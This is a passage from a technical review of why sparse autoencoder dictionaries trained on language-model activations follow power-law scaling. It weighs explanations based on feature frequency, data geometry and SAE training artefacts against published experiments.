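The test is lenient in counting a latent that represents only part of a concept as a success. This hides feature splitting, in which several latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle-sized SAE and eleven in the largest. In the discrete-feature model, ten of those eleven latents would have represented other features.

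### The measured scaling laws

Power laws also appear in SAE training loss. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied how to train SAEs efficiently on larger models in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, and Gao and colleagues followed their approach of seeking the lowest error for a given amount of compute. In the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, provided the researchers chose the best combination of dictionary size and training length for each budget. That loss includes the sparsity penalty, so it corresponds to L(N) above, not to the reconstruction error alone.

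Gao and colleagues measured the reconstruction error separately, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, on GPT-4 and on smaller models built like GPT-4. They divided the error by that of a trivial predictor that always outputs the average activation, so an error of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation remains unexplained. For GPT-4, they fitted a joint law in the dictionary size N and the number k of active latents per token. In the notation used here, it is

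L(N, k) = e^(−0.50) k^0.26 N^(−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k)) + e^(−1.32) k^(−0.085)

The part of the error containing N falls as a power of dictionary size, and the rest is constant. The table gives the values the formula implies for a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, about the size of the paper's largest.

| Active latents (k) | Exponent on N | Increase in N that halves the reducible error | Reducible error | Constant error |
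|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 71 times | 0.100 | 0.199 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 37 times | 0.074 | 0.188 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 23 times | 0.054 | 0.177 |

The exponents are small. With 32 active latents, increasing the total number of latents from about 1 million to 16.8 million reduces the reducible error by 36%, but the total error by only 16%, from 0.36 to 0.30.

The fitted exponents also depend on k. This is a problem for the discrete-feature model, because an exponent that reflected only how often features occur in GPT-4 would be the same for every k. The limit on active latents could partly explain the dependence. If k is 32 and a token already contains 32 features that have latents, the SAE can use a latent for another feature only by dropping one of them. Extra latents then help less than the model assumes, which makes the curve shallower. If so, the exponent should approach the true alpha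 as k grows, but the fitted exponent keeps rising with ln k and doesn't level off. Making k very large wouldn't give the true alpha either, because the formula holds only for small k and reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

The scaling exponent also depends on the SAE's design. Gao and colleagues found a steeper scaling law for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs at an average of 128 active latents. If two designs trained on the same activations give different exponents, at least one exponent isn't a direct measurement of the network's feature frequencies.

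#### The error that remains

The constant is a larger problem for the discrete-feature model, in which the reconstruction error should approach zero. In the GPT-4 fit with k = 32, the constant makes up two thirds of the total error at 16.8 million latents. Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant, but including one substantially improved their fits for both compute and dictionary size. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which an SAE can reduce only extremely slowly.

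Because only k latents can be active at once, a dictionary of any size would also leave some error on tokens with more than k features. If this were the main cause of the constant, we would expect the constant to shrink considerably as k rises, but in the fit, quadrupling k lowers it by only about 11%.

The constant may instead consist of features too rare for any dictionary trained so far to capture, which would be closer to the quanta view. Over a limited range of dictionary sizes, an error that falls very slowly is hard to tell from one that doesn't fall at all. Michaud and colleagues mention an extraordinary number of very rare features as one explanation for what SAEs miss, citing a 2024 note by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, *The dark matter of neural networks?* Their other explanation is that SAEs make wrong assumptions about how networks represent things.

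However, a single power law doesn't easily produce this result. On logarithmic axes, its tail gives a straight line, or a line that steepens towards the end if the number of features is finite, whereas a constant flattens the curve. For rare features alone to flatten it, their frequencies would have to fall more slowly with rank further down the list, so that alpha is smaller there. That is possible, but the frequencies would then no longer follow the single power law that the model assumed at the start.

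#### Larger language models

If larger networks learn more quanta, their activations should be harder to reconstruct with a dictionary of fixed size. Gao and colleagues found that in the GPT-4 family, with k held at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The quantization model can account for both results. Suppose that a network has learned n features with power-law frequencies, and that a dictionary covers the N most frequent of them. The missing features then have a total frequency proportional to N^(−α) − n^(−α). On logarithmic axes this curve has a local slope of

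α / (1 − (N/n)^α)

With alpha = 0.34, the slope is 0.43 for a dictionary that covers 1% of the network's features and 0.36 for one that covers 0.01%. A dictionary of the same size covers a smaller share of a larger network's features, so the larger network's curve should be shallower, as Gao and colleagues observed.

This is one of the few results that connect the two kinds of scaling law, but it has other explanations. A larger network may have more features present on each token, so that a limit of 32 active latents leaves out a greater share of them. It may also add frequently used features, whereas in the quantization model a larger network adds only quanta rarer than those it already has. In both cases the error would rise even if the tail of rare features did not get longer.

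A second connection comes from measuring the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's output. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the loss was what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. For SAEs of different sizes with the same k, the increase in the model's loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error.

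If the reconstruction leaves out the rarest features, and these correspond to the last quanta the network learned, the result should resemble a smaller model. But their average losses can match for many reasons. A stronger test would check, token by token, whether the reconstruction gets the same predictions wrong as a smaller model.

### What rare features would cost

If dictionaries learn features in order of frequency, they must be very large to include rare ones. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many live latents as their largest SAE had. For a language model with 10,000 dimensions, the encoder and decoder for a billion latents would have 20 trillion parameters, not counting those for dead latents.

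Data is a separate constraint. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that appears once per billion tokens would occur about 40 times. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the data needed is proportional to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to dictionary size multiplied by training length, so on this assumption 85 times as many latents would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

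Available measurements suggest that the data requirement grows more slowly, at least for reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE with N latents needed before its error stopped improving grew as about N^0.6 for GPT-2 small and N^0.65 for GPT-4. At those rates, an SAE with ten times as many latents needs only about 4 to 4.5 times as many tokens. Similarly, in the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, the best use of extra compute was to increase dictionary size somewhat faster than training length.

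The data law of the quantization model instead implies that training length should increase faster than dictionary size. If the error from too few latents N falls as N^(−α) and the error from too little data D falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), the best division of a compute budget has D growing as N^(1+α).

This counts against the assumption that each feature needs a fixed number of examples, or at least against the idea that reconstruction error shows when an SAE has learned its rarest features. Those features contribute so little to the average error that it can stop improving noticeably while the SAE still represents them badly. A rule fitted to reconstruction error may therefore underestimate the data needed to learn a particular rare feature. Gao and colleagues also point out that their trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal each latent receives would shrink towards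 zero.

An SAE can describe many rare concepts without dedicated latents by combining common ones. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The discrete-feature model excludes such combinations because it gives every feature its own direction at right angles to the rest. For someone searching a dictionary for one concept, though, a combination is much harder to notice than a single latent with a clear explanation.

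The model also suggests that an experimenter could find a chosen feature with a smaller SAE by changing the SAE's training text, because the frequencies p_i are those of that text. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in a million tokens of a specialised collection, an SAE trained on the collection should need far fewer latents to include it. This experiment would also help to determine whether the concept results describe learning by the language model or by the SAE. If a latent for the concept appeared once the SAE's text contained enough examples, with the language model unchanged, that would show that the network already represented the concept and that only the dictionary lacked it.

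## The case that geometry, not frequency, sets the scaling laws

In the discrete-feature model, a single latent removes all of a feature's error, so a power law in the total error has to come from the feature frequencies. But if the error on one feature or task can fall gradually as capacity grows, the shape of the data can produce a power law even if everything in the data occurs equally often.

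### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as a way of approximating a smooth function. Suppose the inputs fill a cube with d dimensions, and the network divides it into cells of side r and fits the function separately in each. There are r^(−d) cells, so halving r takes 2^d times as many. If the fit is constant within each cell, its error is proportional to r and its squared error to r². If the fit can slope, the error is proportional to r² and the squared error to r⁴. Networks with ReLU units compute functions made of sloping flat pieces. If the number of pieces they can adjust independently is proportional to the number of parameters M, then

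L ∝ r⁴ ∝ M^(−4/d)

The loss that language models minimise has the same exponent, because its excess over the minimum also grows as the square of the error when the error is small.

Raw inputs can have thousands of dimensions, which would make the exponent almost zero. Sharma and Kaplan therefore assume the network maps its inputs to a manifold with far fewer dimensions, keeping only what matters for the task. They take d to be the dimension of that manifold. A large d would also explain why scaling laws hold over such wide ranges, because halving the cell size multiplies the number of parameters needed by 2^d, which is about 9 × 10^15 at d = 53.

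To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in the students' last hidden layer, and the estimates were close to 4 divided by the measured scaling exponent. Replacing the squared error with other powers of the error changed the exponent as predicted. The inputs were spread evenly over their range, so these scaling laws did not come from a power law in frequency.

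The match is much worse for language. Earlier work had measured a parameter exponent of 0.076 for GPT-type models, which corresponds to d = 53, but the measured dimension in a small GPT-2 model was above 90. The theory gives only a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with special structure can be easier to approximate than a typical one. For d = 90 the bound is 0.044, so the measured exponent is consistent with the theory, but the bound is too loose to explain its value. The estimation method also tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the real gap may be wider.

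Defenders of the frequency explanation can point to one kind of structure that would produce such a gap. When a student network learned the sum of a three-input function and a six-input function, its exponent matched that of the six-input part alone, although the data had the dimensions of both. The network could evidently handle the two parts separately, much as the quantization model assumes for skills. Geometry by itself also doesn't explain Neumann and Gros's result in Connect Four, where the network's error rose as positions became rarer, even though the rarer positions were easier to evaluate.

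Sharma and Kaplan also found that the dimension depended on which activations they compared. It was only about 7 for tokens from a single passage, so text may resemble many small manifolds more than one large one.

### Clusters of data

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, models data as many small manifolds whose sizes follow a power law. The model starts from a grid of possible inputs. A link joins two neighbouring inputs if the same function gives the right output for both, and a connected group of inputs forms a cluster. Brill assumes that the format of the inputs has no systematic relation to the structure of the world they describe, and so treats the links as random. Percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links form clusters, then applies to the grid.

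In percolation, all clusters are finite and separate when the share of neighbouring pairs that are linked is below a threshold. Above the threshold, one giant cluster dominates, so a single function describes most of the data and Sharma and Kaplan's account applies without requiring a power law in frequency. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster then acts as a quantum whose use frequency is proportional to its size, but a network has to approximate the function on it gradually. On a grid with at least six dimensions, each large cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4.

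The scaling exponent depends on whether frequency or geometry limits the network more. If a network uses n units of capacity on a cluster, the loss there falls as n^(−c/4), where c is 2 if the network fits the cluster with constant pieces and 4 if it uses linear ones. When c/4 is well above alpha, the loss on each cluster falls quickly once the network gives it capacity, and the total loss falls as the −alpha power of capacity, as in the quantization model. When c/4 is well below alpha, most of the capacity goes to a few large clusters and the exponent is c/4. Brill derives alpha = 1, which puts ReLU networks exactly on the boundary between the two cases, since they fit linear pieces and so have c/4 = 1.

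That value rests on a questionable step. On a high-dimensional grid at the threshold, the number of clusters of size v falls as v^(−5/2). The rank of a cluster is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as v^(−3/2), so the k-th largest cluster should have a size proportional to k^(−2/3). Brill instead equates rank with the share of points in clusters at least as large. This share falls as v^(−1/2) and leads to k^(−2), but it counts each large cluster many times. With k^(−2), the largest cluster would hold 61% of the points. But at the threshold, the largest cluster has a lower dimension than the grid, so its share of the points shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. With a rank exponent of 2/3, alpha is −1/3, and the model no longer produces the quantization model's scaling law.

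The paper's simulations don't expose this problem because they grow each cluster outwards from a starting point, which samples clusters in proportion to their size and so builds in the k^(−2) ranking. Given that ranking, the predicted curves for both capacity and data fit well across 50 random seeds. The learner was a form of nearest-neighbour regression that was given each point's cluster, so the result supports the arithmetic of dividing capacity between clusters but doesn't test neural networks.

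Brill's model extends the frequency explanation more than it competes with it. Brill expects language to lie at or below the threshold, where discrete clusters matter, because language models handle so many unrelated tasks. As evidence, Brill cites an analysis of many languages that found almost disconnected groups of related concepts. Brill offers no mechanism that would push data towards the threshold, but suggests that people select data near it, because far below the threshold there is almost nothing to generalise from, and far above it the single function has too many dimensions to learn efficiently.

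### Tiling competes with discovery

Michaud and colleagues adapted Brill's model to SAEs in their 2025 paper on SAE scaling. They first trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, because the SAE could tile the circle with latents that each covered a shorter arc. A circle could take up dozens of latents this way. An SAE might therefore use additional latents to tile a common manifold more finely instead of representing new, rarer features.

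To see when this happens, suppose that features have frequencies p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on a feature with n_i latents is n_i^(−β). A small β means that each added latent helps only a little, but that the improvement continues for a long time. The best dictionary minimises the sum of p_i n_i^(−β) while the n_i add up to N. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another can't help, so the gain from one more latent must be equal for all features that have any:

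β p_i n_i^(−(1+β)) = constant

Solving for n_i gives

n_i ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let K be the number of features that the dictionary discovers, meaning those with at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, so n_i ≈ (K/i)^γ. Adding these up gives

N ≈ K^γ (1 + 2^(−γ) + … + K^(−γ))

If α < β, γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets is about K^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so K ≈ (1−γ)N. A fixed share of the latents therefore goes to new features however large the dictionary gets. If β < α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant, ζ(γ). Then K ≈ (N/ζ(γ))^(1/γ), which grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the ratio of features to latents falls towards zero. Here, the leftover error on common manifolds outweighs the error from missing features and sets the exponent of the loss.

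The table compares the two regimes at α = 0.5, with the counts that these formulas give for 100 million latents.

| Regime | Discovered features | Loss | Example | Features found with 100 million latents | Increase in N that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α < β | ∝ N | ∝ N^(−α) | β = 1 | about 25 million | 4 times |
| β < α | ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) | ∝ N^(−β) | β = 0.05 | about 190,000 | about 1 million times |

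The loss follows a power law whether a dictionary is finding new features or refining old ones, so the scaling curve alone doesn't show which is happening.

A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only about 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. Under the assumed power law, the most frequent feature is about five billion times as frequent as the three-millionth, so even a tiny improvement in reconstructing it reduces the loss more than learning a new feature would. Setting the two gains equal with β = 0.05 gives 2.9 million features, in line with the simulation. By the same calculation, half the latents would go to the manifold in a dictionary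 of only about 1,600.

### Whether real dictionaries tile manifolds

The size of β depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point lies at the same distance from the centre. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, they measured a β of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, and the loss had not levelled off. This β is well below the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that they had tentatively considered for alpha in SAE features.

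When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The SAE probably uses two latents for each dimension, one for each sign, because a latent can only take positive values. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

Distance from the centre corresponds to how strongly a feature is present, and earlier work had found such variation in language models. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't distort SAE scaling. It also supports the frequency explanation. If a manifold in eight dimensions takes only about 16 latents, the remaining latents in a larger dictionary must represent other features. The number of discovered features is then again proportional to N, and a power law in the loss again requires a power law in the frequencies.

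Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. Latents that tile a small manifold should have decoder directions very close to those of their neighbours. In SAEs from layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model, nearest neighbours were closer than expected by chance, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined, which had 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents did not fire on any of more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the latents that did fire in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues speculate that training may at some point have pushed the SAE towards tiling a manifold there.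 SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, did have many nearly parallel latents, but these could be duplicates.

This test would detect dense tiling of a circle, where 26 evenly spaced latents are enough to bring the cosine between neighbours above 0.97. It's much less sensitive in higher dimensions. If 10,000 latents point in random directions over a sphere in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a typical latent is about 20 degrees away, a cosine of about 0.94. A dictionary could therefore use thousands of latents on such a manifold without producing the pairs that the test detects.

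Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a further reason to doubt the test. They used five SAE designs to study continuous concepts, such as colours, temperatures and days of the week, in Llama-3.1-8B. For three of these concepts, they compared ways of identifying which latents belonged to the same manifold. Similarity between decoder directions failed, while statistics on which latents fired together worked well. The comparison used only three latents per concept, but there is reason to expect the same result elsewhere, because latents that cover distant parts of a manifold needn't point in similar directions.

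Bhalla and colleagues' main result partly undercuts the reassuring experiment with varying radius. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Individual latents covered limited stretches of a concept, and these stretches overlapped considerably. On the manifold for years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others responded to the decade. They call this dilution, an intermediate state between a compact set of latents that spans the manifold and a set of separate tiles. In their synthetic tests, the state depended on sparsity, with a TopK SAE giving the most compact solution at about k = 4 and moving towards dilution as k increased.

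This shows that SAEs trained on a real language model spread manifolds over more latents than they need. It doesn't show that β is below α, because the improvement eventually levelled off and the experiments did not track the number of latents per manifold over a long range of dictionary sizes. The number of latents on a common manifold should grow in proportion to N if β < α, but stop growing if the manifold saturates. The number of San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fits proportional growth, since it and the number of live latents both rose about 11-fold. But that is one concept, and nobody has shown that its latents tile a continuous manifold.

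### Overlap in a narrow network

Geometry can also produce a scaling law without manifolds. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the loss of language models to crowding, since a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. This account concerns the language model's width m, the number of dimensions in its activations, so it applies to neural scaling laws but not directly to dictionary size.

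They used a toy model that compresses a long list of features into m dimensions and then tries to recover it. Feature i is present with probability p_i, at a random strength between 0 and 2. A matrix W assigns each feature a direction, and the model computes

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Training minimises the squared difference between y and x. Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks weights towards zero. Positive weight decay led to weak superposition, in which the model represents roughly the m most frequent features and ignores the rest. Negative weight decay pushed every feature's vector towards length 1 and led to strong superposition, in which the model represents all the features but their vectors overlap.

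With weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features the model leaves out:

L ≈ (4/3)(p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …)

This is the same as the frequency account, so feature frequencies that follow a power law with s above 1 make the loss fall as m^(−α). Liu and colleagues use α for the rank exponent, which is s here. In experiments with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, power-law frequencies produced an approximate power law in the loss, while exponentially or linearly falling frequencies did not.

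With strong superposition, all three distributions gave losses close to a power law with an exponent near 1 (1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies). This happens because a feature that is present also produces a small false signal for every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. When many directions are spread as evenly as possible in a model of width m, the typical overlap is about 1/√m, so the squared error falls as 1/m regardless of the feature frequencies.

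Frequency matters again if the distribution is steep enough. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small, so rarer features have to crowd together. If s is above 1, the total frequency of features beyond rank m²/2 falls as m^(−2(s−1)). In a second set of experiments, with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, the measured exponent under strong superposition was approximately

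max{1, 2(s−1)} = max{1, 2α}

Once alpha exceeds 0.5, frequency sets the exponent even with strong superposition. This rule is odd because a sum of two falling powers should eventually follow the slower one, which has the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the error towards whichever group of features makes it fall faster, but they observed the rule and haven't derived it. It may not hold far outside the narrow range of widths they tested.

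Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) to find out which regime language models are in. An output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. These models are in strong superposition because they give every token a direction, even though they have tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. After allowing for a constant that depends on the model family and the test text, the loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

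The exponent was similar for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes to measure scaling. Their parameter count M grew with width m as about m^2.52, and their loss fell as M^(−0.35), so loss fell with width as about m^(−0.88).

Token frequencies in these models have a rank exponent near 1, so alpha is near zero. If tokens were the relevant features and superposition were weak, additional width would barely reduce the loss. Defenders of the frequency explanation can reply that tokens are not quanta. A language model has to be able to output every token in its vocabulary, so it needs a direction even for rare tokens, but it may lack rare skills in its inner layers. Random directions would also produce the 1/m fall in squared overlap, so that fall does not show that overlap causes the loss.

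The wider models were also deeper, so an exponent for width includes improvements from the additional layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the processing in those layers, which their toy model omits. They argue that a well-proportioned model would balance the two sources of loss, so both would fall at a similar rate. However, they don't measure the two separately.

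The Chinchilla exponent also fits a theory in which frequency matters. Brill suggests that a network's usable capacity may grow with its width m instead of its parameter count. With alpha = 1, the loss would then fall roughly as 1/m, the same rate that Liu and colleagues derive from overlap.

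## The case that the dictionary itself shapes the frequencies

The frequency and geometry explanations both start from the features of the language model. A third explanation starts from the SAE, whose training can split one feature across several latents or merge several features into one latent. In the strongest version of this explanation, latent frequencies could follow a power law even if feature frequencies don't.

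### Feature splitting

Feature splitting replaces one latent with several, so each fires less often. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, for example, has eleven San Francisco latents where a smaller dictionary has one. Suppose a latent that fires on 1% of tokens splits into two that are equally common and never fire together. Each new latent fires on 0.5% of tokens, even though the feature still occurs on 1%.

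Splitting doesn't necessarily change the slope of the rank-frequency curve. If the frequencies follow C i^(−s) and every latent splits into q equal parts, the parts of latent i each fire with frequency C i^(−s)/q, and the last of them has rank qi. The new frequency at rank r is therefore

C q^(s−1) r^(−s)

The slope is still s. With s = 1 the new curve lies exactly on the old one, and with s = 1.5 and q = 2 it is 41% higher at every rank.

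The slope does change if frequent latents split into more parts than rare ones. Let the number of parts be proportional to p_i^θ. As long as sθ is below 1, the new slope is approximately

s′ = s(1 − θ)/(1 − sθ)

With θ = 0.25, a feature 16 times as frequent as another gets twice as many latents. A slope of 0.7 then becomes 0.64, and a slope of 1.5 becomes 1.8, so alpha rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with no change in the language model. Only a slope of s = 1 stays the same. With θ = 1, all latents fire equally often and the curve is flat. Manifold tiling is one way that more frequent features can get more latents, and in Michaud and colleagues' allocation model it gives θ = 1/(1 + β).

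### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent does not fire on tokens where a more specific one does. A token about a dog contains both an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature. An SAE can reconstruct them with two active latents, one for each feature, or equally well with one latent whose direction is the sum of the two. If it uses the single latent, the animal latent only has to fire for animals that have no latent of their own.

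Suppose animals appear on 1% of tokens, in ten equally common kinds, and nine of those kinds have their own latents. Without absorption, the general animal latent fires on 1% of tokens and the nine specific latents fire on 0.1% each. With absorption, the animal latent fires only on the tenth kind, or 0.1% of tokens, so the tenfold drop at the start of the curve disappears and the curve is flat. General latents tend to fire more often than specific ones, so absorption mostly lowers the top of the curve.

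In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example of a latent whose frequency on certain inputs changed with the size of the SAE while the underlying model stayed the same. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For one of these models, Google's gemini-embedding-2, the latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab" in the smallest SAE, 24% in an SAE with 2,048 latents, and 95% in the largest. The SAE with 2,048 latents had a separate latent for "ab", which fired on 87% of those inputs.

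The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

### Composed latents

A composed latent has a direction that mixes several features. Peng and colleagues call such latents molecules and the underlying features atoms. One latent in their 4,096-latent SAE fires on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Their largest SAE has separate latents for these three topics. A composed latent fires more often than any one of its features. If three features each occur on 0.2% of texts and never together, the latent that merges them fires on 0.6%.

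Other composed latents fire only when several features occur together. Suppose trees and sidewalks each appear in 1% of texts, and both appear in 0.8%. An SAE might learn a latent for the pair, which fires on 0.8% of texts, and separate tree and sidewalk latents that each fire on only 0.2%. The two features were equally frequent, but the pair latent fires four times as often as either of the others, so this part of the curve is steeper.

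Combinations can produce an approximate power law even when the frequencies of the underlying features don't follow one. If 100 features each occur independently on 10% of tokens, a dictionary with a latent for every feature, pair and triple would have 100 latents that fire on 10% of tokens, 4,950 on 1% and 161,700 on 0.1%. On logarithmic axes, these steps follow a line with a slope of about 0.6. No real SAE would learn every combination, but the average token here contains ten features, so an SAE limited to five active latents could reduce its reconstruction error by learning some of them.

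### Sparsity targets and inactive latents

The sparsity target fixes the mean firing frequency and, as the prefix example shows, affects how much splitting and absorption occur. The auxiliary loss that many SAEs use to revive dead latents also shapes the frequencies. It trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave. When this works, it moves them from zero to the low end of the frequency curve. In *SynthSAEBench*, some latents fired less than once per million samples despite this loss, mainly when the sparsity target was very low. The benchmark's rarest features are set to occur about 500 times per million samples, so these latents' frequencies don't match those of any feature. The paper suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

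### Tests with known features

Researchers can test for these effects by training SAEs on artificial activations built from features with known frequencies. Three papers have done this with Zipfian frequencies. They measured how well the SAEs recovered the features, which gives some indirect evidence, but they did not test whether the latents' firing frequencies followed the imposed slope.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used 800 features in ten clusters of 80. For each sample, they chose a cluster according to Zipf's law, with a rank exponent of 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 or 2.0, and combined eight of its features. They trained TopK SAEs with only 80 latents and matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction. The number of latents per cluster grew faster than the cluster's frequency p, as p^1.26 to p^1.46. With a rank exponent of 1.0, the count scaled as p^1.34,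 so the most common cluster had about 36 latents and the least common, a tenth as frequent, had fewer than two.

This allocation would distort the frequencies. At s = 1, each feature occurs on 3.4% of samples in the most common cluster and 0.34% in the least common, where both percentages are of all samples. If latents fired only for their own cluster and shared its samples evenly, those for the most common cluster would fire on about 7.6% of all samples. The one or two latents for the least common cluster could fire on every sample from it, which is 3.4% of all samples. A tenfold difference in frequency between features would shrink to about a twofold difference between latents.

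The matches are not very reliable, because the activations had only 20 dimensions. Even a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.68 with the nearest of 800 features, and trained latents averaged only 0.74 in a control experiment with equally common clusters. But random matches would be spread evenly over the clusters, so they can't explain why common clusters received so many latents.

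*SynthSAEBench* is larger, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and includes correlated features and hierarchies like the one for animals. Its default rank exponent is 0.5, and its frequencies are scaled to lie between 0.05% and 40%. A plain power law with this exponent would span a factor of 128, so if the frequencies span that whole range, a factor of 800, they can't follow one. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents.

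The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. It follows that

latent frequency / feature frequency = recall / precision

A latent with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9, for example, fires 12.5% more often than its feature. In *SynthSAEBench*, allowing more active latents raised average recall and lowered average precision, so latents fired more often relative to their features. The slope would stay the same if the ratio of latent frequency to feature frequency were the same for common and rare features, but the averages don't show whether it is. The best SAEs reached about 0.88 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Simple supervised classifiers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent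 features, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the rank exponent from 0 to 1 and the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288, with about 60 features present per sample. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features. They recovered the features well when there were few of them and their frequencies were similar, but recovery fell sharply as the number of features grew or the frequencies became more unequal. With 12,288 equally frequent features, TopK latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with the features they were matched to, not much better than random directions.

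An SAE's firing frequencies can be wrong even when its directions are right. With 3,072 equally frequent features, the ReLU SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.98 with the true ones, but about 67 latents fired per sample instead of 60, so the mean firing frequency was 12% too high. With 6,144 features, the similarity was 0.97 and about 77 latents fired, so the mean was 28% too high. An SAE's encoder has to choose the active latents in a single step. When Choi and colleagues kept the learned directions but optimised the latents' strengths separately for each sample, reconstruction improved considerably.

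The paper's method, ConSDL, does this throughout training and recovered directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Its frequencies should therefore be close to the imposed ones, although many weak false firings could raise the frequencies without much effect on the recovery scores. The contrast with ordinary SAEs suggests that much of the distortion comes from how SAEs are built and trained. However, the features in these experiments occurred independently and had no hierarchy, so the conditions that cause absorption were absent.

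### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents when they start from different random weights. According to Song and colleagues, the overlap between such runs can be as low as 30% for standard ReLU SAEs. If latents simply reflected the language model's features, both SAEs should learn the same ones whatever their starting weights.

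Song and colleagues obtained better agreement with TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M. They paired the latents from two runs one to one, and the cosine similarity between paired directions averaged about 0.80. This is close to a best case, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The 0.80 figure also isn't directly comparable to the 30%, which is a share of latents.

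Agreement depended strongly on frequency. The table groups the pairs by the lower of their two firing frequencies.

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs of latents | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

So the rare end of the curve, which matters most for the tail exponent, is the least reproducible. This doesn't prove that rare latents are artefacts, because some may have had too few examples for their directions to converge. The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, and a latent from the rarest group would fire only about 50 to 1,200 times over that many tokens. The artificial data showed a similar trend, but it was weak or absent when the imposed frequencies were very unequal (s = 2).

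Latent pairs with low similarity also differed in content. A language model rated how closely the automatically generated explanations of the paired latents matched, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

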